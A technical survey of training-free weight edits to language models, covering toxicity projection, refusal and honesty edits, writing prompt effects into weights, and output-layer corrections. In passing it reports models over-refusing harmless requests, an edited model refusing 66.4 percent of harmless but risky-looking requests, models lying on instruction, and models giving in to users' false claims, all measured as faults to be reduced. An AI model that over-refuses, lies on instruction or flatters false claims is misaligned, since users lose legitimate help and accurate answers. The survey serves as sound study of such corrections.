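Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Its loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates a cleaned-up version of DPO's first step. They derive this for a simplified model with a single matrix W between the hidden state x and the token scores. Each pair then contributes to the first gradient, up to a constant factor,

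w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors of the next tokens in the two texts. Substituting the factor model gives

(a⁺w⁺ − a⁻w⁻)μᵀ + w⁺fᵀBᵀ + (w⁺ − w⁻)gᵀCᵀ + noise

The second term contains the toxic directions, and the others are unrelated to toxicity. DPO reduces the noise by averaging over many pairs. ProFS estimates B separately and removes only that, so it should need less data.

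The derivation is only suggestive, because real networks are nonlinear and DPO takes many steps. The algebra also doesn't quite fit the edit. The formula has B on the input side of the gradient, which would suggest W(I − P), whereas ProFS projects the output side.

A measurement on GPT-2 itself is more convincing. For each MLP matrix, Uppaal and colleagues calculated the proportion of DPO's first gradient G that lies in the toxic subspace, |PG| / |G|. It was well above the value for a random matrix, especially in later layers, and it rose as they increased the sample from 8 pairs to 128. Training therefore starts partly in the direction that the formula finds, but the measurement doesn't show where it ends up.

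### ProFS against trained DPO

The table gives toxicity scores in percent for GPT-2's continuations of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. In the last two rows, the experimenters swapped the labels of some pairs.

| Pairs used | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 |
| 500, with 10% of labels swapped | 42.1 | 26.5 |
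| 500, with 50% of labels swapped | 51.4 | 28.2 |

DPO with 2,000 pairs lowers toxicity to 36.4 percent, and the constructed edit lowers it further with 50 pairs. With 500 pairs, the edit takes 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO.

Wrong labels have little effect because swapping a pair only turns its row t in T into −t. The singular directions depend on the rows only through the sum of t tᵀ, which stays the same when t becomes −t. Only the estimate of μ changes slightly. By contrast, a plain difference of averages would be close to zero with half of the labels swapped.

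The same property means that ProFS would produce nearly the same edit if every label were swapped. It finds the axis along which the two sets differ and deletes it, without using the labels to tell which end is bad. This works for toxicity because harmless text contains almost none of the toxic component. For a trait with two active ends, such as formal and informal style, deleting the axis would suppress both.

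The comparison also somewhat favors ProFS. Its perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO's stayed at 29.8, so a DPO run allowed to raise perplexity as much might have removed more toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues also tuned the number of directions for ProFS by cross-validation but ran DPO with settings from earlier work. They report that ProFS was almost always more effective than DPO on models with 6 to 7 billion parameters too, where it changed average accuracy on seven general tasks by less than 0.7 percentage points.

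The evidence is weaker for broader preferences. After Mistral 7B was edited using 500 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o mini judged its answers better than the original model's in 78.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.1 percent after DPO. Such judgments can mean little. In one published example, a user asked for help with a fake banking website, and the edited model replied with longer and longer versions of "You can't", the last of which added that the user would probably succeed but get caught. GPT-4o mini judged this reply better than the original model's.

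### Distributing the change over heads and neurons

ProFS applies the same projection to a whole matrix. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, divide the network more finely, into the individual attention heads and MLP neurons that write to the residual stream. They measure a separate steering vector for the attention block and the MLP block of each layer, as the difference between average block outputs on two sets of the model's own responses. Each component i then gets the rank-one change

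ΔWᵢ = λᵢ u kᵢᵀ

where u is the steering vector for its block, scaled to length one, and kᵢ is Wᵢᵀu, also scaled to length one. These are the same output direction and input pattern as in the projection edit. The difference is that λᵢ can have either sign and varies from component to component.

To set λᵢ, Sun and colleagues take the cosine gᵢ between u and the component's average output. A formula ignores the components whose cosine is small and edits the others in proportion to the excess:

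λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

For example, if ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16. A head with a cosine of 0.10 is unchanged, one with 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one with −0.30 gets λ = −3.5. The signs of λᵢ and kᵢ combine so that every edited component writes more along u on average than before. Unlike a projection that deletes u, this edit can strengthen a behavior.

The next table shows refusal rates under two kinds of jailbreak attack, and truthful choices on questions that invite common misconceptions. General accuracy is the average over math, programming and commonsense questions.

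| Model and target | Target score before | After | General accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, refusal | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, refusal | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

Refusal rose sharply in all three models, but the loss in other performance ranged from almost nothing to 16 points. On the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary steering at moderate strength reached 78.9 percent refusal and kept general accuracy at 48.1, so the choice between steering and the edit depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The edit had a clearer advantage on the smaller Llama 2. The edited model refused 66.4 percent of harmless requests that look risky, up from 60.1 percent before the edit. Steering with a similar rate of such mistakes reached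 only 60.5 percent refusal under attack.

Some effects transferred well beyond the data used to compute the vectors. The truthfulness edit also raised accuracy on a second hallucination test from 41.5 to 54.2 percent. A vector for short reasoning, which Sun and colleagues measured on grade-school math, cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning on competition problems from about 6,700 tokens to 4,100. But the edit seems to have shortened reasoning too much for harder material. On graduate-level science questions, the edited model used 5,299 tokens and answered 44.4 percent correctly, while a variant with a different input pattern used 8,780 tokens and answered 67.5 percent.

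Sun and colleagues also adapted the fact editor AlphaEdit to refusal, replacing its optimized target values with activations measured from refusals. This eliminated gradient descent, but the edit had almost no effect, raising refusal by Llama 2 7B only from 49.9 to 50.3 percent. The adapted editor changed a single MLP layer, whereas the successful refusal edits were concentrated in a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers. The edits that shortened reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons.

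The comparison with trained edits is less informative. Full fine-tuning on the same responses raised refusal but also made the models refuse harmless requests, and rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. But the trained models saw only examples of the desired behavior, while the steering vector came from both sets of responses. A method such as DPO, which trains on the contrast, would have been a fairer comparison.

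### Choosing weights by contrast

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) used a contrast to decide which individual weights to shrink. Their main target was lying on instruction. They asked the model 25 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, each with both an instruction to answer falsely and an instruction to answer truthfully. A second edit used 25 questions about gender, with instructions to give sexist or fair answers.

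Each column of a weight matrix multiplies one coordinate of the input, called a channel. The method measures how active each channel is under both instructions and calculates, up to a constant factor,

contrast = (activity when told to lie) − 2.7 × (activity when told to be truthful)

A channel with activities of 6 and 2 gets a contrast of 0.6, and one with 5 and 2 gets −0.4. The method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the contrast, then rescales the 4 percent of weights with the highest scores in each attention and MLP matrix. Depending on the model, it shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign. Most of these weights had almost no effect. Between 0.1 and 0.8 percent of the weights were in channels with a positive contrast, and editing only those worked equally well.

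The figures below are averages over five models with up to 8 billion parameters. "Instruction" means a system prompt that tells the model to be honest or fair regardless of its other input.

| Test | Unedited | Instruction | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers when told to lie, Liars' Bench | 63.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Honest answers when told to lie, AI Liar | 54.5% | 53.8% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
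| Sexist answers when told to be sexist | 57.9% | 30.2% | 50.9% | 24.3% |

Adding the fairness instruction to the edited model reduced sexist answers further, to 11.9 percent. A language model graded these answers, and a small preliminary study with human raters found a weaker effect. The raters saw sexist content in 53 percent of the unedited models' answers and 38 percent of the edited models', a difference that could be due to chance. For larger models of one family, the edit no longer beat a simple instruction. On Liars' Bench, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reached 82.8 percent with the honesty instruction and 69.8 percent with the edit.

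Controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting random weights of roughly similar size changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 points on average. An edit built from differently worded instructions to be truthful had no effect on lying, even though it selected 91 percent of the same weights as the edit built from instructions to lie. Presumably, most of the shared weights had little to do with lying.

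Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues then rewrote their facts in seven prompt formats, built edits from 200 pairs in one format and tested them in the others. In the other single-turn formats, the four edited models answered honestly 95.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 percent under steering and 65.3 percent with no intervention. In conversations where the model had already given a false answer, the edit made Llama and Qwen more honest but Phi and Falcon slightly less honest.

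The edit is better described as removing obedience to certain orders than as removing dishonesty. Deleting weights chosen from prompts that request a wrong answer for a fictional story reduced lying by 22.2 points, compared with 13.5 for weights chosen from explicit orders to lie. Lying under pressure, with no order to lie, didn't change. The sexism edit for Llama, built without any prompts about lying, raised the model's honesty on Liars' Bench from 37.9 to 74.7 percent.

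This explains the main off-target effects. The edit reduced Llama's compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as playing a character who holds a mistaken belief, from 96.7 to 68.0 percent. When the edited model didn't comply, it usually corrected the claim instead of refusing. Across the five models, the falsehood edit lowered scores by 3.4 points on a general knowledge test and 6.2 on a test of formatting instructions. The sexism edit reduced how often Qwen followed harmless style requests, such as writing in rhyme, from 87.5 to 66.7 percent.

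In the same experiments, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues projected the contrast direction out of every layer's output. Honesty in one Qwen model changed by between −19 and +15 points, depending on the prompt format, and honesty in Falcon fell. A direction can reliably distinguish two instructions even if the model does not use it to act on them.

### What trial and selection still decide

None of the three methods uses gradient descent, but all of them include selection steps.

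| Method | What the formula computes | What trials decide |
|---|---|---|
| ProFS | The toxic directions | How many to remove, and the first layer to edit |
| Steer2Edit | Both directions, and the relative strength of each component | The budgets for heads and neurons, and how sparse the edit is |
| Rescaling by contrast | The ranking of the weights | The set of prompts and the multiplier, plus the contrast threshold for sexism |

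The choice of layers can matter more than the formula. When Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2's 24 layers, toxicity fell from 48.0 to 26.8 percent. Applying it to layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6 percent, and applying it to all layers left toxicity at 49.8 percent and damaged the model's fluency. Earlier research suggesting that later layers handle meaning guided the search, but the factor model doesn't determine which layer to start from. A statistical procedure for choosing the number of directions usually suggested two or three, but the final numbers came from cross-validation, two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.

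Sun and colleagues describe their edit as a closed-form, single-step solution, which it is once three settings are fixed. To choose those settings, they tried five values of each, for 125 combinations. For Llama 2 7B, they tried another 125 on a finer grid around the promising region. They discarded candidates that produced gibberish on 20 short prompts and ranked the rest by the target behavior on held-out data. They left heads or neurons out of the search where editing them had made no visible difference. The whole search takes minutes because each candidate needs only one application of the formula and a small evaluation.

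Constructing the edit for instructed falsehood takes only 25 questions, but choosing its settings took about 22,000 generated answers per model, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared five sets of prompts at six strengths. They tried only 15 candidates for steering and three for the honesty instruction, so the methods had unequal chances to find a good setting. They kept the final test items separate, so the scores aren't inflated by reuse. When they used the best single set of prompts for all five models, the edit's lead over the strongest alternative shrank from 4.3 to 1.8 points on Liars' Bench, and on AI Liar a lead of 2.9 points became a deficit of 0.3. The edit still made the models much more honest, but most of its advantage over other methods came from choosing the prompts separately for each model.

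## Can the effect of a prompt be written into the weights?

Measuring an activation contrast requires two sets of texts that differ in one behavior and little else, and such sets are hard to write. It is easier to run the model on the same question with and without an instruction in front of it, and any difference in the activations is then due to the instruction. If a formula could write that difference into the weights, the model would follow the instruction even when it isn't in the prompt.

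Training can already write a prompt's effect into the weights. Context distillation runs gradient descent on the weights until the model gives the same outputs without the prompt as it did with it. A constructed edit aims for the same outputs but calculates the weight change with a formula instead of gradient descent.

### An exact identity for one token

For a single token, the formula is exact. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention block followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention block's output at some token without the prompt, a* its output with the prompt, and δ = a* − a the shift that the prompt causes. Within one layer, the prompt can reach the MLP at this token only through the attention output. An edit M therefore reproduces the prompt's effect on the MLP if the edited matrix turns a into what W made of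 a*:

(W + M)a = Wa*, and so Ma = Wδ

Many matrices satisfy this, and Dherin and colleagues take the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. This is the ROME problem with a as the key, Wa* as the value, and the identity matrix in place of C, so the ROME formula gives the solution:

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

The edit again has rank one, but here a run with the prompt supplies the value that ROME needs gradient descent to find.

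In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the edited block's final output would still lack δ. Adding δ to the last bias vector fixes this. Copying a prompt's effect exactly therefore requires both a rank-one matrix edit, like those used for facts, and an added vector, like those used for steering. Dherin and colleagues tested this combination on a 10-layer transformer they had trained to solve linear regression problems given in its prompt. The layer outputs of the prompted and edited models differed by about 0.000001.

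Computing δ requires a run with the prompt, so for a single token the edit saves no work. The identity holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned something from its prompt. The weight changes accumulate as the model reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues rewrite them as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of added changes can be written that way. Their experiments give better evidence for a link with training, because in the regression transformer the implicit weight changes caused by examples in the prompt pointed in much the same direction as the gradients from fine-tuning on those examples.

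### Why the edit differs from token to token

Both a and δ depend on the token. Attention weights each part of the prompt by how well it matches the current token, so the same instruction shifts different tokens in different directions. For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix and suppose that a prompt has these effects on three tokens:

| Token | a, without the prompt | δ, the shift to reproduce | Shift from the best single edit |
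|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Third | (1, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) |

The exact edit for the first token has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. It shifts the third token by (0, 1), where the prompt shifts it by (1, −2). No other matrix can satisfy all three rows either. The third token's a is the sum of the other two, so any matrix that is right for the first two must shift the third by the sum of their shifts, (1, 1). The last column shows the edit with the smallest total squared error:

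```
M = [ 0    1 ]
    [ 0   -1 ]
```

It misses each token by 1 in the second coordinate. In a real model, *a* has hundreds or thousands of entries, so an editor can fit a small sample of tokens exactly, but the edit also has to work on tokens outside the sample. Dherin and colleagues tested such edits on a single-layer regression transformer with samples of 1 to 100 queries. With few queries, the fitted edit was much more accurate on those queries than on new ones, and the difference shrank as the sample grew.

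The difficulty comes partly from the type of attention. In linear attention, each prompt token i contributes a vector vᵢ multiplied by the match between its key kᵢ and the current token's query q. The total shift is then

δ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

The expression in brackets is the same for every token, so the prompt amounts to one fixed matrix. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* that adding bias terms to such networks can reproduce the effect of worked examples exactly and permanently. Ordinary attention rescales the matches to add up to one, so each token's weighting depends on the whole prompt and on the token itself. The expression in brackets then can't be separated from q, so a permanent edit can only approximate the prompt's effect.

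### Fitting one edit to many tokens

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turned the token-level edits into a reusable one. They collect a and δ for many tokens from example texts and compute two averages, which they call a thought vector and a thought matrix:

thought vector = (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

thought matrix = (Wδ₁a₁ᵀ + … + Wδₙaₙᵀ)(a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₙaₙᵀ)⁻¹

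The vector has the smallest total squared distance to the individual shifts. It is also an activation contrast between the same texts with and without the instruction. The matrix solves the least-squares problem from the example above and has the form of MEMIT's update without the term that protects old associations, so the formula doesn't penalize side effects on other text.

The algorithm edits the model one layer at a time. For each example, it runs the original model with the instruction and the partly edited model without it. Both runs include the model's answer so that their tokens line up. At each layer, the algorithm measures the remaining difference between the attention outputs, computes the vector and the matrix, multiplies them by a step size, and adds them to the weights. The differences measured at later layers therefore include the effects of earlier edits. The algorithm can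 repeat the procedure on more examples.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) notes that the original proof covers a plain MLP, whereas many current models use a gated one. A gated MLP passes the input through two matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry, so Mazzawi and colleagues fit a separate update for each matrix. Their test model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, also has no bias vector at the MLP's output, so they approximate adding the thought vector by fitting a change to the last matrix.

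The table compares the original model, which has the instruction in its prompt, to the edited model, which does not. The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three one-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word | 97.4 | 92.7 |
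| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

Most of these edits used five or ten examples. One that used ten also made the model rewrite toxic sentences politely. The toxicity score fell from 90.5 percent for the original sentences to 6.2 percent with the edit and 6.7 percent with the prompt. But the edited model kept less of the original meaning, with a similarity score of 62.2 compared with 68.1 for the prompted model.

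The edits work well when the instruction only has to select an operation the model performs reliably, such as adding the numbers it is given. The 31-point drop for capitals with a fixed edit is harder to explain, because the model knows the capitals in both conditions. Changes of wording were a bigger problem. With 32 dictionary entries, accuracy fell from 91 to 42.7 percent when the test questions were phrased differently from the questions used to construct the edit. Even with four entries, it fell from 100 to 83.3 percent. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest tuning the penalty on large edits. They did not compare the edits with fine-tuning.

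This method also involves some search. The step size was 0.1 for arithmetic and 1 for most other tasks. For dictionaries of 16 or more entries, the edit worked only after the fitted matrices were reduced to their 40 largest components. The arithmetic score is the highest test accuracy in ten steps, so the stopping point was chosen using the test results.

Other recent methods use similar fits. Merzin, Elisha and colleagues published *In-Context Compilation* in 2026, a method that, in the description by Skianis and Likas, writes a context's activation shift into the weights in closed form. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) fits a matrix and a bias to the effect of worked examples on each layer's attention output. If each row of Z is a token's representation without the examples, and the same row of O is the shift that the examples cause, the method minimizes

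(1/N)|ZΔW + Δb − O|² + ρ|ΔW|²

where N is the number of tokens and the same Δb is added to every row. Subtracting the column averages from Z and O, and writing the results as Z̃ and Õ, gives the solution

ΔW = (Z̃ᵀZ̃ + NρI)⁻¹Z̃ᵀÕ

Δb = (average row of O) − (average row of Z)ΔW

The setting ρ penalizes a large ΔW. When ρ is very large, ΔW shrinks to zero and Δb becomes the average shift, which is a steering vector. When ρ is small, ΔW follows the differences between tokens more closely and is more likely to overfit the sample. The formula doesn't determine the best value of ρ, which has to be found by testing.

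An edit can also reproduce a prompt's effect without any of these fits. Skianis and Likas gave language-model editors sixteen worked math problems and asked them to change the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given only the question, the edited model solved 59.1 percent of test problems, up from 40.8 percent. Telling the unedited model to reason step by step gave 59.0 percent, and showing it the sixteen examples gave 67.4 percent. A rank-one change to a single MLP matrix had the effect most similar to that of the step-by-step phrase, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two shifts. A scripted edit based on the one-token formula averaged only 12.8 percent on their word tasks, although they caution that a better implementation might do more.

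### When an added vector can replace a weight change

These methods all convert a shift in activations into a change in weights. Whether they can match fine-tuning depends on how much of a fine-tuned model's behavior such shifts can express in the first place. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, addressed this with a calculation for small changes to a gated MLP:

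MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose we add a small vector Δh to the input h. To a first approximation, the output changes only through the two products W_gΔh and W_uΔh. If we instead leave h alone and change the weights slightly, the same expression appears with (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h in their places, plus one extra term, (ΔW_d)m. An added vector therefore has the same effect as a change to the first two matrices if

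W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h

The extra term comes from the MLP's last matrix, which ROME and ProFS edit. A vector added after the MLP can supply this term directly, so Adila and colleagues prefer that position to one before the MLP. They add the vector even later, at the end of the whole block, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, because fine-tuning changes the attention block too. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output made up only 40 to 70 percent of the block's output by size.

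The approximation is inaccurate for large changes because it ignores their squares and products. Weight edits to an MLP also differ from a linear adjustment at the end of the block, however small the changes are. The edits affect only what the MLP adds, while the adjustment acts on the sum of the MLP's output and the original stream. For example, a block that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, turns 2 into 4 and leaves −1 unchanged. Tripling F changes the outputs to 8 and −1. No multiple of the whole sum gives both, because getting 8 requires doubling it, which changes −1 to −2.

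To test how much this matters, Adila and colleagues trained small adapters that compute an added vector from each token's activations, and put one after every block. They compared these adapters with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks of reasoning, math and long inputs. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA, 0.41–0.45% of parameters | Adapters, 0.04% | One fixed vector per layer, 0.003% |
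|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapters came within a point of full fine-tuning with about a tenth of LoRA's trainable parameters. They beat LoRA on the two smallest models but not on Qwen. A single vector per layer, the same for every token, did worse than the adapters on all three models. Having fewer parameters may explain part of that gap, but the gap also fits the conclusion from the one-token identity that a shift suited to one token is wrong for another.

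Gradient descent found all of these vectors, including the fixed ones, so the experiment shows that activation shifts can reproduce most of the effect of fine-tuning, but not whether a formula could find the right shifts. If a fine-tuned model already exists, the shifts are easy to find by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) does something close to this, replacing weight updates with vectors added to the outputs at every token position, and reports nearly identical accuracy. But this method needs existing weight updates, whereas a prompt can supply a target before any training.

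### Repairing a robot's misreading

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested edit of this kind, made to a robot-control model called π0.5, which has about 3.35 billion parameters. Its language model processes camera images and a written instruction together, and a second network, the action expert, uses the result to produce arm movements. In simulation, Abbas and Seraj told the robot to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". It nearly always picked up the cube but usually let go of it before reaching the bowl, and it completed the task in 9 of 64 attempts.

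They recorded 21 moments at which the robot released the cube too early, and replayed them with the same images but different wordings. When the cube was renamed, the model still released it early in all 21 replays. Moving the phrase "in the bowl" next to the mention of the cube reduced the early releases to between one and three. The model seems to have taken the original instruction to mean that only the banana belonged in the bowl. With the explicit wording "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the robot succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts with unedited weights, compared with 3 of 32 under the original wording.

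The edit makes the model process the original instruction as it processes the explicit one. For each of the first 17 layers of the language model, Abbas and Seraj collected 72 keys, one for each of 72 positions in the input, by averaging over six of the recorded moments. A key is the input to the MLP's second matrix under the original wording. The matching value is the difference between what the layer adds to the residual stream under the explicit wording and under the original. With the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the edit is

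ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

This is MEMIT's least-squares solution with the identity matrix in place of the ordinary keys' statistics. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable, and the matrix to invert is only 72×72. V comes from two sets of forward passes.

Several simpler edits had already failed when tested on the recorded moments.

| Edit | Early releases left, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Push the image positions along a direction that separates cube from banana, two attempts | 21 |
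| Copy the shift at 40 fixed prompt and robot-state positions, half strength | 15 |
| The same, full strength | 13 |
| The same, double strength | 8 |
| Copy the shift at those positions and at 32 image positions | 0 |
| Copy the shift at the 32 image positions only | 0 |

In a smaller check, copying a single average shift at the robot-state positions also failed to prevent any of the six releases. The direction separating cube from banana changed with the wording, but pushing along it had no effect, so it was correlated with the error but did not cause it. The shift that mattered was in the image positions, which receive 13 to 44 percent of the action expert's attention. The explicit wording changes the activations there by only 2 to 4 percent of their size. Abbas and Seraj's working hypothesis is that the model incorporates the instruction into its representation of the scene, which the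 action expert then uses to determine whether to keep holding the object.

They froze the edit and tested it on 128 new starting positions. Successes rose from 27 to 106, with 81 failures repaired and 2 successes broken. This gain is far larger than the noise. Repeating a test with unchanged weights typically changed about a third of the outcomes, but in both directions. They also ran a matched random control on the first 64 starting positions.

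| Condition | Successes of 64 |
|---|---|
| Unedited, two runs | 13 and 9 |
| Random edit of the same size | 9 |
| Constructed edit | 50 |
| Unedited, with the explicit wording | 57 |

The edit therefore recovers most of what the better wording achieves. A smaller version, restricted to the image positions and nine layers, scored 102 of 128, compared with 19 for the unedited model in the paired run. Writing the same change into the action expert worked less well. On another 64 starting positions, the unedited model succeeded 5 times. Editing the action expert raised this to 20, and editing the language model raised it to 55. The required change was about as large as the weights in the action expert, but typically 1.7 percent of the size of the weights in the language model.

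The edit had unpredicted effects on some other tasks. Success at picking up eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64 attempts, and success at putting the cube to the left of the bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Success at putting it to the right stayed at 0 of 32. Success rates on the remaining tasks did not change significantly, but many of those comparisons used only 32 attempts, too few to detect a moderate loss.

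Abbas and Seraj did most of their searching before they applied the formula. They had to find a wording that worked, and then the positions at which to copy its effect. They later released a tool that selects the recorded moments by rule and builds the edit automatically, though a person still has to supply the better wording. On new starting positions, the tool raised success from 8 to 36 of 64.

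For some failures, no rewording of the prompt produces the right behavior. The robot never picked up a flat box, because the box's long side is wider than the gripper's opening at its usual angle, and ten edits failed to fix this. When it confused a yellow block with a Rubik's cube that had a yellow face, no rewording moved the arm away from the cube, so there was no better activation pattern to copy. Abbas and Seraj recommend editing when some input makes the network do the right thing, and training when none does. They didn't compare their edits with fine-tuning, so their advice to train rests on the failure of those edits, not on evidence that training would have worked.

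## Can an edit be derived from what the model reads out?

Copying a prompt's effect into the weights requires a prompt that already produces the right behavior. Someone without such a prompt can start instead from the readout, the map from an internal state to the output of interest. The simplest readout is the model's last matrix, because the effect of changing it on the token scores is exactly predictable.

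### Where the effect is exactly linear

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the current token and multiplies the resulting vector h by the output matrix W_U:

z = W_U h

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h. Adding a vector d to one row changes that token's score by d·h and leaves the other scores the same.

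Suppose the output matrix's rows for two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tokens score 2 and 1 when the model's internal state is (2, 1). Adding (0, 1.5) to the second row raises the second token's score to 2.5, so it now leads. The same edit changes neither score when the state is (2, 0). The effect of an edit to the output matrix can therefore depend on the model's internal state, even though the matrix is applied after all the other computation.

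The scores affect behavior indirectly. The model converts them to probabilities, picks a token, and processes that token as part of its next input, so one changed token can alter the whole answer. But the editor at least doesn't have to guess how later layers will respond.

### HeadEdit

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, tried to correct three errors that remain after alignment training: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, and giving in to users' false claims. For each error, they collected pairs of desirable and undesirable completions to the same prompts and measured the difference between the final states h in each pair. They subtracted the average difference and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remaining differences were largest. With these directions as the columns of V, the edit is

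h' = (I − αVVᵀ)h

z' = W_U h' = W_U(I − αVVᵀ)h

Since only the product matters, changing h in this way is equivalent to changing the output matrix by

ΔW_U = −α(W_U V)Vᵀ

The rank of this change is at most the number of columns in V. Each column is an input pattern, and W_U times that column is the matching output direction, a list of score changes for the whole vocabulary. The change is the same kind of projection, with strength α, as in ProFS, the toxicity edit, but ProFS applies it to a matrix's output and HeadEdit applies it to the input of W_U.

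HeadEdit applies its correction during decoding instead of storing the changed matrix, and He and colleagues got their improvements by correcting only the first generated position. A permanent change to W_U would also affect every later token, so these results don't show that it would work as well.

The table compares HeadEdit with DPO, which trained LoRA adapters on the same pairs, by the percentage of correct decisions or answers. The tool and refusal tests include cases where the model should call a tool or refuse, so suppressing the behavior entirely doesn't give a high score.

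| Task and model | Unedited | HeadEdit | DPO | DPO, then HeadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen3 4B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| Tool use, Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| Refusal, Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| Refusal, Gemma 3 4B | 65.7 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Refusal, Llama 3.2 3B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 85.7 |
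| False claims, Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| False claims, Gemma 3 4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| False claims, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

HeadEdit improved on the unedited model in all nine cases and beat DPO in five. DPO did better against false claims on all three models. Some of HeadEdit's gains had drawbacks. On Qwen, it reduced unnecessary tool calls from 97.8 to 52.9 percent of the cases where no tool was needed, but judging by the accuracy figures, the edited model also skipped about a fifth of the calls it should have made.

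He and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 8 and strengths (α) from 0.25 to 16 on separate development questions. They didn't need to search over layers because the method always acts at the output. For Llama's tool use, they also changed the formula so that V included the average difference, which the standard version subtracts. DPO's search covered three values of its main setting and the choice of training epoch.

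Edits using random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect on behavior, even when He and colleagues scaled them to change the token scores by as much as HeadEdit did. Still, a simple classifier could predict the model's behavior from the component of h in a random subspace, especially at higher ranks. This matches the experiments on honesty and the robot, where a direction could also predict a behavior without controlling it.

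HeadEdit and DPO produced quite different score changes, with cosine similarities of 0.19 for Qwen and 0.29 for Gemma. Yet the coordinates Vᵀh, measured in the original model, explained 57 percent of the variance in DPO's score changes on unseen prompts for Qwen and 43 percent for Gemma. In the rank-one form u vᵀ, the constructed edit's input patterns (v) help predict when training changes the output, but its output directions (u) differ from those produced by training.

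### Editing the row that ends the reasoning

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, edits a single row of the output matrix and stores the change. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer and mark its end with a special token. To stop the model from looping, Yao's edit, Protected FisherGate, raises this token's score when the model keeps rechecking a solution it has already found.

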